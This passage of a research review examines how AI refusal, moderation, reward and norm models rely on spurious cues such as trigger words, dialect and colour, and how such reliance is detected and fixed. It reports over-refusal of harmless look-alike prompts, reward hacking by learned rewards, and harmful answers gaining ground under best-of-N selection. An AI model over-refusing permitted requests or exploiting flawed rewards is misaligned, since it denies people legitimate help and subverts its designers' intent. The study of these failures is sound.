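Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal, an effect they call "fear". They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, in English only.

In one test, one word in harmless prompts that a model had refused was replaced with a synonym without harmful associations. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms kept the meaning. If those checks are reliable, this is good evidence that the wording itself affects the verdict.

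To score words in general, they first looked for an effect that harmful words have in common. They added one of 24 harmful words to each of 96 prompts, and a neutral word of matching length to a second copy, for example "bomb" and "garden". For prompt p and word pair w, they calculated

D(p, w) = h_harm(p, w) − h_neutral(p, w)

where h is the hidden state just before the model begins its reply. Averaging D over all prompts and words cancels what is particular to any one of them and leaves a shared direction, μ. Adding 1.5 times μ to the hidden state raised refusal in all eight models, by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size raised it by at most 2 points, so μ does influence refusal.

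They then appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts and measured how far each one moved the state of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, and words such as "bomb" and "hack" scored somewhat lower. For 40 words across the whole range, the ranking by score closely matched the ranking by effect on refusal (rank correlation 0.92). For the other seven models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. The scores differ between models, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

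A second version of the table used harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Adding the table's ten highest-scoring words to 20 new prompts of this kind raised refusal by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. But in nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have been judging what it saw as a different request, so this test is weaker evidence of reliance on surface cues than the synonym test.

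Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal rate on a benchmark depends partly on the incidental wording of its prompts. They did not test whether safety training causes this sensitivity, and some of it could come from earlier training.

### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues' remedy adds a stage before ordinary safety training, using 250 harmless look-alikes from the XSTest benchmark and 500 harmful prompts. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulls together the hidden states of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds, while the later layers stay frozen. This reduced the gradient overlap between harmful prompts and look-alikes, so later training on refusals should affect the look-alikes less.

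| | Harmless look-alikes answered (OR-Bench) | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard training | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, with contrastive stage | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard training | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with contrastive stage | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, standard training | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, with contrastive stage | 85% | 91% |

Safety scores fell by only 1 or 2 points for the two larger models and rose for the smallest. The models also did well on XSTest, but its prompts were part of their training. When the researchers instead added XSTest look-alikes to ordinary safety training, the models answered 69%, 53% and 59% of OR-Bench prompts. Such examples therefore helped more in the contrastive stage.

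The method also lowered Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a language model acting as judge preferred the resulting model's responses to the standard model's in only 46% of comparisons. Someone must collect the look-alikes in advance, although the gains carried over to benchmarks from other sources.

### Sentence patterns

Surface cues can also be grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) trained OLMo 2 models on factual statements in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of the parts of speech. The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern. When the same facts appeared in another area's pattern, accuracy fell to 40–51%, and the largest model did no better than the others.

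The models' accuracy stayed at 90–93% when key words were replaced with their opposites but the sentence pattern was kept. Accuracy fell to 13–24% when random words filled the same pattern, so the models did not follow grammar alone. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the effect in existing models, including GPT-4o. They report that associations between sentence patterns and subject areas can make a model's refusals of harmful requests less reliable.

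### Dialect and identity terms

Wording also carries information about who is speaking or being spoken about. This has long been a problem for toxicity classifiers, which score text for abuse and help platforms decide what to remove. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the early findings. Dixon and others (2018) showed that words naming a group can become false signals of toxicity if they appear disproportionately often in abusive training examples. Sap and others (2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

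These errors can have different causes. A classifier can learn to associate identity terms with abuse even if every label is right, because the abusive examples mention some groups too often. With dialect, some of the labels were doubtful. Sap and others found that annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when told its likely dialect. Adding more examples labeled by the same annotators would therefore preserve the error.

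Recent studies still find that models judge text by surface cues such as identity terms and dialect. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black". The services flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, but missed hate expressed in coded language. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one popular classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. In emotion detection, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that a popular model wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Annotators fluent in the dialect labeled the tweets that used it most heavily, so the higher rate is less likely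 to come from annotators misreading it.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hate that contains no slurs or profanity, and on harmless text that resembles hate, such as mentions of identity groups and replies quoting abuse. The results for English were:

| System | False alarms on harmless text | Misses on hate without slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
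| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The keyword list caught hate largely through identity terms, the same words that caused its false alarms. The larger Qwen3Guard model did much better in English but still missed 77% of such hate in Hindi written in Latin script. The last three systems are designed to screen requests to language models, so this was not their intended task. Two of the researchers also work for a company that builds safety detection systems.

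General-purpose language models acting as moderators can flag harmless content or miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. For example, Llama flagged a harmless remark in which someone disclosed something about themselves, and OLMo did not flag a statement that excluded a group without using a slur.

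### How this differs from a norm penalty

A reinforcement learning agent that maximises r − λĉ has a separate predicted violation, ĉ, which its designers can inspect and weight with λ. A model fine-tuned to refuse uses the same weights to judge the request and write the reply. Its closest equivalent to λ is α, which applies only during training. The direction μ can partly replace a separate score, but researchers have to fit it to each model.

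Training on fixed examples also involves no search for high-scoring behaviour. An agent with a norm penalty looks for high-reward acts that the norm model fails to penalise, whereas a refusing model's errors depend on the requests people send. A test on representative requests should therefore predict its error rate fairly well as long as the mix of requests stays the same. However, people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for requests that it fails to refuse.

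The difference shrinks when developers train refusal with reinforcement learning. In one variant, Xue and colleagues used a rule-based reward that checked whether a response was harmful, and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. Refusal of the hard look-alikes rose from 17% to 98% with Alpaca and to 57% with the triggers. The reward depended on the response, not the wording of the request, so the fault probably lay in how the policy generalised.

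A learned reward can also be at fault. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score replies for use in training language models. Rule-based conversion of the prompts and replies from mainstream English to African American Language lowered the models' accuracy at picking the better reply by 4 points on average. One model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN before the conversion, but favoured the reply that disclosed it afterwards.

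All 17 models also scored mainstream wording above wording converted to African American Language. Clumsy conversion may partly explain this, since speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of such conversions at only about 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models preferred the mainstream wording, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of accuracy than for a general preference against the dialect, although the accuracy test used only converted text.

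## How can reliance on a spurious correlate be detected before deployment?

Mire and colleagues found the dialect problem in reward models by converting the same replies into another dialect and scoring them again. A held-out test rarely reveals this kind of problem, because its examples contain the same correlations as the training data. A larger held-out set does not help, because accuracy is an average weighted toward common cases.

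*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that no statistic computed from the texts, a feature and the labels can decide whether the feature is spurious, because that depends on why the feature and the label are correlated. A useful test therefore has to add either cases missing from the data or a person's judgement of what should matter.

### The crossed test set

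The simplest addition is a test set that combines every value of the cause with every value of the correlate and scores each combination, or cell, separately. In this invented example, model A relies partly on colour and model B does not:

| Cell | Share of held-out data | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue vase | 47.5% | 99% | 96% |
| Grey vase | 2.5% | 40% | 96% |
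| Grey box | 47.5% | 99% | 96% |
| Blue box | 2.5% | 55% | 96% |
| Held-out accuracy | | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Worst cell | | 40% | 96% |

A designer who compared the models by held-out accuracy would choose model A, which misses 60% of the grey vases. The cells also separate misses (grey vases) from false alarms (blue boxes).

Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy for some groups. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic online comments and measured its accuracy in 16 cells, one for each combination of eight identity groups and two labels. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy in the worst cell was 59.0%. A later model, RoBERTa, did much better than BERT on a separate task designed to catch reliance on overlapping words, but its accuracy in the worst toxic-comment cell was lower, at 55.7%. Resistance to one correlate is therefore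 poor evidence of resistance to another.

The test needs enough examples in the rare cells. A held-out set of 1,000 contains only 25 grey vases, so model A's 40% score on them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 400 grey vases, it would be about 2.5 points. Taking the lowest score among many small cells also exaggerates the problem. If a model is truly 90% accurate in all 16 cells and each has 25 examples, the lowest observed score will average about 78%.

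A score may also be low because grey vases are hard to see on a grey floor. Designers can check this by training a second model on data in which colour and object type are unrelated. If that model also fails on grey vases, poor visibility is the likelier cause.

### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs give a more direct test, but someone has to construct them. Designers need pairs that change only the correlate, such as a vase and a repainted copy, and pairs that change only the cause, such as a vase and an unbreakable copy. Without the second kind, a model that flags everything would pass, because its answer doesn't change when the vase is repainted.

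*DynaCF* (2026) scores such pairs for reward models that compare two replies. It first computes the margin m, which is the reward of the preferred reply minus the reward of the rejected one. It then rewrites the preferred reply to neutralise its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and computes the new margin m′. It records the change |m − m′| and whether m′ is below zero, which would mean that the preference has flipped. For example, if m is 0.8 and m′ is −0.1, the change is 0.9 and the preference has flipped.

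*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) recommends testing for reliance on information attached to a question, such as a quality score beside each answer, by removing the information, moving it to a wrong answer, and attaching it to every answer, while keeping the question unchanged. A similar test for agents that learn norms by watching other agents is to give those other agents an irrelevant habit.

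*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of images about social norms in 16 countries. In one image of a Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four fish, which is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". In the other, the plate has three fish and the gift is neutral. Annotators from each country checked the labels of the 3,272 pairs. The model classifies each image separately as following a norm, violating one or neutral, and must get both right for the pair to count. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right. A model that gave both images the same answer would get every pair wrong, because the two labels always differ.

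Under this scoring, PaliGemma 2, a small model, got no pairs right, although it looked passable on norm-following images. Its results match those of a model that labels every image as following a norm. Even the best of the 21 models did poorly. F1 in the table is a score out of 100 that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| | Pairs right, from images | Pairs right, from written descriptions | F1 on violating images |
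|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 23.0% | 32.7% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% | 17.9 |

These scores are weak evidence of reliance on spurious correlates. The models still failed on more than half of the pairs when a written description replaced the image, so missing cultural knowledge probably explains much of the result. Most of the pairs are also not strictly counterfactual. In 27.6% of them, one image is an edited version of the other, but 65.2% consist of two separately generated images and 7.2% of retrieved photographs, so their backgrounds can also differ. Only 21.7% of the pairs compare a violation with a neutral image. The pairs also change the relevant behaviour, so they show whether a model responds to it. Showing that a model relies on the background would require pairs that keep the behaviour the same and change only the background.

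Even careful edits can give misleading results. Ravuru and Srivastava had people check 100 edits that removed a surface pattern from a text, and 94 preserved the correct label. They also warn that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed. When an edit removes several patterns at once, the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

### Saliency maps

Computing a saliency map requires only the trained model and some inputs. The map shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, which for a reward r and a feature xᵢ is the gradient ∂r/∂xᵢ. Tien and colleagues computed this gradient at each step of an episode for their misidentified rewards. For the feeding robot, the gradient for the signed distance between spoon and mouth was positive almost throughout, but a correct reward's gradient would have changed sign once the spoon passed the mouth.

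For the arm that learned to spin, the reward's gradient with respect to rotation speed was only slightly positive. Mapping how widely each feature varied made the fault clear. In an invented example, a gradient of 0.05 on a feature that varies by 40 units moves the reward by 2, while a gradient of 0.5 on a feature that varies by 1 unit moves it by only 0.5.

These episodes came from agents that had already learned the bad behaviour, and the researchers knew the true reward. The same positive gradient would look correct on recordings where the spoon stays in front of the mouth.

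Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on dog photographs and X-rays, and planted a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background that marked one class. To check whether a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to other images and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as not relying on it if less than 10% did.

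Saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but they were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes highlighted a planted signal in a model that did not use it. In a study with 200 people, those who had not been warned about spurious signals could not detect the faulty models with any of the three kinds of explanation. Only a method that tests for a concept the user chooses helped those who had been warned, and only when the signal was visible. A saliency map can therefore suggest a counterfactual pair to try, but a map that shows no spurious signal is not a reason to trust a norm model.

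### Distance between rewards

Another approach compares the whole learned reward with a trusted one. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and others introduced in 2020, first removes differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best, such as a bonus for entering a state that the reward takes back on leaving it. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

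D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that rise and fall together in exact proportion have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

The EPIC distance depends on the sample. In the simplified feeding example, the true reward −|d| and the learned reward d are equal until the spoon passes the mouth. Ignoring EPIC's first step, the distance between them is 0 over a sample at d = −30, −20 and −10, and 1 over a sample at d = 10, 20 and 30, where they are exact opposites.

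Tien and colleagues found the same problem. On the reward's training data, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one, with an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233, but on the states that the trained agents visited it was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. The EPIC distance on the training data did reveal a problem early when they hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model. It was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the model had the food as an input.

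The main obstacle for norms is that designers of a learned norm model usually lack the trusted reward they need. They can write one for a simulated test room, where a program has a record of which objects are fragile. Training an agent on the norm model and comparing it with a reference agent under the learned score takes more compute, but the trained agent reaches the states that matter.

### Colour against shape in a thousand agents

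Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined that result with more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

They first found that the original test was flawed, because shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Their version used a small maze with no dead ends and objects in pure colours, which also cut a training run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training mazes, and then tested each one on the same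 1,000 mazes.

Episode length was the measure of competence, because a trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent needs about 96. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of mazes counted as a full preference for it.

When choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. The researchers attribute this to the agent receiving an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem.

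To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured green over red also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The apparent preference for colour was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers could not explain the results of a further experiment. They trained another 100 agents to find a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel, and these agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

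They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and gave them 11 choices between objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel.

A test result for one trained norm model may not hold for the next one, so designers should repeat the crossed tests after every retraining, even if the data and code have not changed. Supporting a claim about a training method takes many training runs. If ten models from the same method all pass, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If one run in 500 goes wrong, it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one bad model. A designer who will deploy only one model can test that model directly instead.

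The mazes were tiny, and the researchers doubt the details would carry over to richer images. But they cite earlier work by D'Amour and others, who found in several other domains that retraining a model with a new random seed can change its performance on unfamiliar data without changing its test performance.

### Disagreement between models

Designers can test for reliance on a spurious correlate by training several norm models on the same data with different seeds and checking whether they disagree on the same unlabelled cases. If six of ten models flag a grey vase and four do not, the training data did not determine whether the vase should be flagged. Designers do not need to suspect beforehand that the models rely on colour, but some cases must contain the correlate or the cause but not both, because the models will agree on ordinary held-out data.

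Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement. If each training run is equally likely to produce a model that relies on either of two features, five models will all rely on the same one about 6% of the time. Models can also share a bias. Most of the first 100 maze agents went to the yellow gem rather than the red line, so if the designer had meant "go to the line", most of them would have agreed on the wrong goal.

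### Searching for correlates nobody has suggested

Crossed sets and pairs test only the correlates that their designers thought to vary, and the other methods depend on which cases people chose to examine. Lists of known correlates are probably incomplete. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models for language and confirmed that familiar biases, such as length and overconfidence, persist. They also found new biases related to the styles of particular models and the order of the answers.

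Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. The programs run on 5,000 examples. A pattern survives if its association with a label holds in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
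4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning, and a second model checks the edits. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the edits significantly lower its probability for the associated label.

On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the search found ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern had a very strong association with a label in the data (an odds ratio of about 10), but neither model relied on it, so stopping at step 2 would have raised a false alarm. On toxic comments, the search found six of the eight identity groups without using identity labels, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with the labels returned only insults.

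Similar tools exist for other models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used counterfactual filtering to identify six likely biases in reward models, including a preference for cues that make a reply look more complete or professional without improving it. For image models, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a trained network's internal activity into separate concepts and uses gradients to look for spurious ones, without needing labels for the bias. This method would suit a norm model that works from camera images.

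Designers can also search for spurious correlates in a simulator. They keep a vase in place, vary the colours, lighting, furniture and positions randomly and independently, and regress the norm model's score on all of these settings. Any setting with a clear effect is a candidate, even if nobody suspected it. The search can find only correlates that the simulator can vary.

Automated searches have similar limits. Ravuru and Srivastava's method finds only correlates that a short program can express, so it misses ones such as topic or style. When they applied its first two steps to six preference datasets, none of the 95 candidates for one dataset survived. They could not tell whether that dataset contained no surface cue or one that their programs could not describe. When a search finds a feature, such as the shirt colours in NormGym, someone who knows the community still has to decide whether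 it is spurious.

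## Which remedies remove the dependence, and at what cost?

After someone who knows the community judges a feature spurious, the designers have to stop the norm model from relying on it. The most direct way is to add training examples in which the feature doesn't predict the label. Some newer methods instead change how the model learns, so nobody has to edit examples or identify the feature.

### How many counterfactual pairs does the rug need?

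In the invented example of the blue rug, the norm model trained on 1,000 steps. The rug matched the label in 98% of them and the vase reading matched it in 95%, which gave them weights of 3.89 and 2.94. Because the rug outweighed the vase reading, the model let the agent step on a vase on the bare floor.

Suppose the designers now add counterfactual pairs. Each pair keeps whatever is underfoot and shows it once on a rug and once on the bare floor, with the same label both times. Half the pairs contain a vase and half do not, so violations and harmless steps stay equally common. Within each pair the rug matches the label exactly once. After n pairs, the share of examples in which it matches is

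(980 + n) / (1,000 + 2n)

Changing the rug does not affect the vase reading, which is still right 95% of the time. The verdict on a vase off the rug therefore flips when the rug's share falls below 95%, which first happens at n = 34 (1,014 / 1,068, or 94.9%).

| Pairs added | Rug matches the label | Weight of the rug | Predicted probability of a violation for a vase seen off the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
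| 0 | 98.0% | 3.89 | 0.28 |
| 34 | 94.9% | 2.93 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 66.0% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 52.3% | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Thirty-four pairs are enough for a classifier with a cut-off at 0.5, but an agent that uses the probability itself can need more. After 34 pairs, the delivery agent with λ = 1 assigns a value of about 0.50 to both the route over the vase and the route over the empty rug. It therefore takes the long way round, which has a value of 0.60. This keeps the vase safe, but the agent still avoids a harmless rug. After 100 pairs, the route over the empty rug has a value of 0.68, and the agent takes it.

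Adding new pairs never brings the rug's weight to exactly zero, because the rug still correlates with the label in the original 1,000 steps. The designers can bring it to zero by copying every original step and changing the rug in the copy. The rug then matches the label in exactly half of the 2,000 examples, but this takes 1,000 edits.

The remedy also lowers accuracy in familiar rooms from 98% to 95%, because the rug was informative there and the model now ignores it. Only a better vase recogniser would recover the difference.

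The calculation assumes that the edits leave no visible trace. If the designers edited only steps with vases, any trace would coincide perfectly with violations and become a new spurious correlate.

### Too much synthetic video

This risk applies to norm models that work from camera images, because their counterfactual examples usually come from a generative model. Tong and colleagues built a generator that takes a recorded robot demonstration, changes the background or lighting in the first frame according to a text prompt, and produces a matching video from every camera. They trained a cloth-folding policy on different mixtures of real and synthetic recordings. Their robustness score rises as errors in unfamiliar scenes fall, and drops if errors in familiar scenes grow.

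The score was 56.4 with equal amounts of real and synthetic data and 60.3 with twice as much synthetic data as real. It fell to 36.6 at three times as much, recovered to 53.9 at four times, and fell again to 41.5 at five. Each mixture has only one reported score, so some of this unevenness may be noise, but the gains clearly did not keep growing. Every mixture also led to higher errors in familiar scenes than real data alone.

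Tong and colleagues propose using a statistic of the images' features to choose the mixture before training. The statistic correctly identified the three-to-one mixture as the worst, but it rated the five-to-one mixture almost as highly as the two-to-one mixture, which had the best score.

On a real robot arm, a policy trained on the chosen mixture picked up a toy in front of a new background in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 5% for the policy trained on real data only. It also did better in the original scene (70% against 40%), so part of the benefit may have come from having more data. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the generated videos can introduce new spurious correlations.

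### Editing the causes instead

Changing the rug requires someone to suspect the rug. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this requirement by editing the causes. Their reward models score a chatbot's answers, and tend to favour answers that are long or heavily formatted. If two answers differ only in factual accuracy, length cannot explain why one is better, whether or not anyone has thought of length. The method, called Crome, works as follows:

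1. Take about 60,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is marked as better.
2. Have a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) name five causal attributes of a good answer, such as factuality and relevance. Further prompts check the list.
3. For each attribute, have the language model rewrite a preferred answer to make it worse, or a rejected answer to make it better, while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair with a known preference.
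4. Take two answers to the same question, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie.
5. Keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

Let Δ be the difference between the scores of the two answers, and let σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) be the predicted probability that the first is better. For pairs with a preference, training minimises −log σ(Δ). For ties it minimises

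−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest when the scores are equal. It rises from 0.69 at Δ = 0 to 1.13 at Δ = 2, so it penalizes the model for preferring either answer.

The ties are necessary because a language model cannot change one attribute in isolation. When it makes an answer clearer, it often makes it longer too. Length then predicts the winner in the new pairs, and the augmentation teaches the bias it was supposed to remove. The clear long answer and the vague short one are equally useless when attached to an unrelated question, so labeling them a tie trains the norm model not to reward length by itself.

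Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation by training a version only on the edited causes, without ties. It did worse than every version with ties. They also tried two other kinds of tie, one between an answer and its paraphrase, and one between a good answer and a poor one rewritten to match the good one's content. The ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which rewords RewardBench or adds irrelevant text to it.

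The table gives the percentage of pairs that reward models built on Gemma 2 9B ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that uses answers to other questions but does not target particular attributes. Its training set was about as large as Crome's.

| | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
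| RewardBench, safety questions only | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

The first row alone favors RRM. Crome's gains on RewardBench were stable over three training runs, but when the model scored each answer separately, RRM did better on difficult chat questions, at 69.2 against 65.8. When the smaller open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, Crome scored 85.2 on RewardBench and 67.9 on reWordBench, so the method benefits from a good editor but does not need the strongest one.

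Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models under selection pressure. They generated N answers to each harmful prompt and had a reward model pick the best. When N was 2, the picked answer was harmful in 32.2% of cases with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary model. When N was 32, the figures were 39.4% and 42.1%. They point out that Crome's advantage grew with N. But harmful answers still became more common under both models as N grew, so Crome slowed the exploitation of the reward but did not stop it.

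### Where the causal rubrics are weak

Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an idealised reward model with k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited examples. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to

√(log(k + ℓ) / m)

With five causes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 only doubles the number of examples needed to keep this term constant. This formalizes the claim that nobody has to list the spurious features. But the theorem assumes that editing a cause never changes a spurious attribute. That assumption fails when making an answer clearer also makes it longer, so the proof does not cover the case the ties were designed for.

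The ties may not fully cover it either. They train the model to give length no credit when both answers are irrelevant, but a flexible network could learn this and still reward length whenever the answers are relevant. The test without ties suggests that the training carries over to some extent, but it doesn't show how far.

Labelling two answers a tie when both are paired with an unrelated question also works better for judging quality than for judging norms. Instructions for poisoning someone are unacceptable even in reply to a question about train times, so labelling them a tie with a soup recipe trains the model to ignore harm. Crome's safety scores rose anyway, so this effect was probably small in these data, but adapting the method to norms would require a different source of ties.

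Errors in the list of causes do more damage. If the language model wrongly lists a confident tone as a cause, step 3 produces thousands of examples that teach the reward model to reward confidence. If the language model leaves out a real cause, no edited pair teaches that cause, and content-matched ties can teach the reward model to ignore it. In the highway example, weather changes whether a gap between cars is acceptable. If the list included only gap and speed, the method could label a merge in fog and the same merge in sunshine as a tie.

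The method also requires a lot of generation, about eleven new examples for each original before filtering. Srivastava and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the resulting model resists spurious features very different from those in the augmented data.

### Preferences with reasons

When a person compares two behaviours, asking why is cheaper than constructing a counterfactual pair. Hwang and colleagues use such reasons in the experiments where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes and colour gave the answer away. Their method, ReCouPLe, turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ with a trainable network. A frozen language model turns the task description into a list θ and the reason, "the cube is larger", into a list ψ. The reward is the dot product φ · θ, which the method splits into a part explained by the reason and a remainder:

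r∥ = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / (ψ · ψ)

r⊥ = φ · θ − r∥

Training adjusts φ so that r∥ alone accounts for the person's preference and r⊥ is the same for both trajectories. A looser variant requires only that the difference in r∥ outweigh the difference in r⊥. A further term prevents r∥ from making up the whole reward.

The mechanism depends on having several tasks. In the picking task the larger cube was always red, and in the placing task it was always blue. An ordinary model can reward redness in one task and blueness in the other, because θ identifies the task. With ReCouPLe, the same quantity, φ · ψ, has to account for the preferences in both tasks. If that quantity measured redness, it would predict the wrong preferences in the placing task.

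With a single task, the loss would not stop the network from encoding redness in φ · ψ and treating it as size. The colour and background tests all used at least two training tasks with opposite pairings. The reason therefore helps the network make good use of varied data but probably cannot replace that variety, just as demonstrations from several tasks are needed to rule out a ban on the whole kitchen.

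After the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy on the picking task was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| Picking only, no reasons | 54.0% |
| Picking and placing, no reasons | 60.0% |
| Picking and placing, with reasons | 82.0% |
| Picking and placing, with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons | 78.3% |

Models that worked from camera images gained more. Their accuracy rose from 16.7% to 70.7% with two tasks and to 96.0% with four. In another test, the preferred trajectories had a blue background in one pushing task and a grey one in the other. Accuracy after the background colours were swapped rose from 23.3% to 79.3% in the first task and from 11.3% to 90.0% in the second. The looser variant did best in this test because the reasons varied from one comparison to the next. More data also helped once it included reasons, and accuracy on picking reached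 91.3% with 2,000 comparisons per task.

The method did worse than the same training without reasons in one case. After pooled training on four tasks, it ranked 86.0% of swapped pairs correctly for pulling the cube, compared with 90.7% without reasons.

All of this depends on the reasons being true. In the cube tasks they were correct by construction, and in the pushing tasks a program drew them at random, favouring the parts of the known reward that best explained the preference. People are less reliable. For example, someone who dislikes a robot's route may say that it went too fast when they were actually bothered by how close it came to a child.

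### Splitting the representation

Reward models can also be built to throw away irrelevant information themselves. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, take the internal representation of a language model and split it into two parts, one meant for causal information and one for everything else. Only the causal part feeds the reward. Three further pressures shape the split:

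- A penalty on the information in the causal part discourages it from storing more than it needs.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original representation from both parts together, so that neither can be empty.
- A second network, the adversary, tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make it fail.

On preference data from other sources, the factored reward model ranked 85.6% of answers to maths problems correctly, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. For dialogue, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. A language model trained on the factored maths reward solved 89.6% of unfamiliar problems, compared with 83.1% for one trained on the standard reward.

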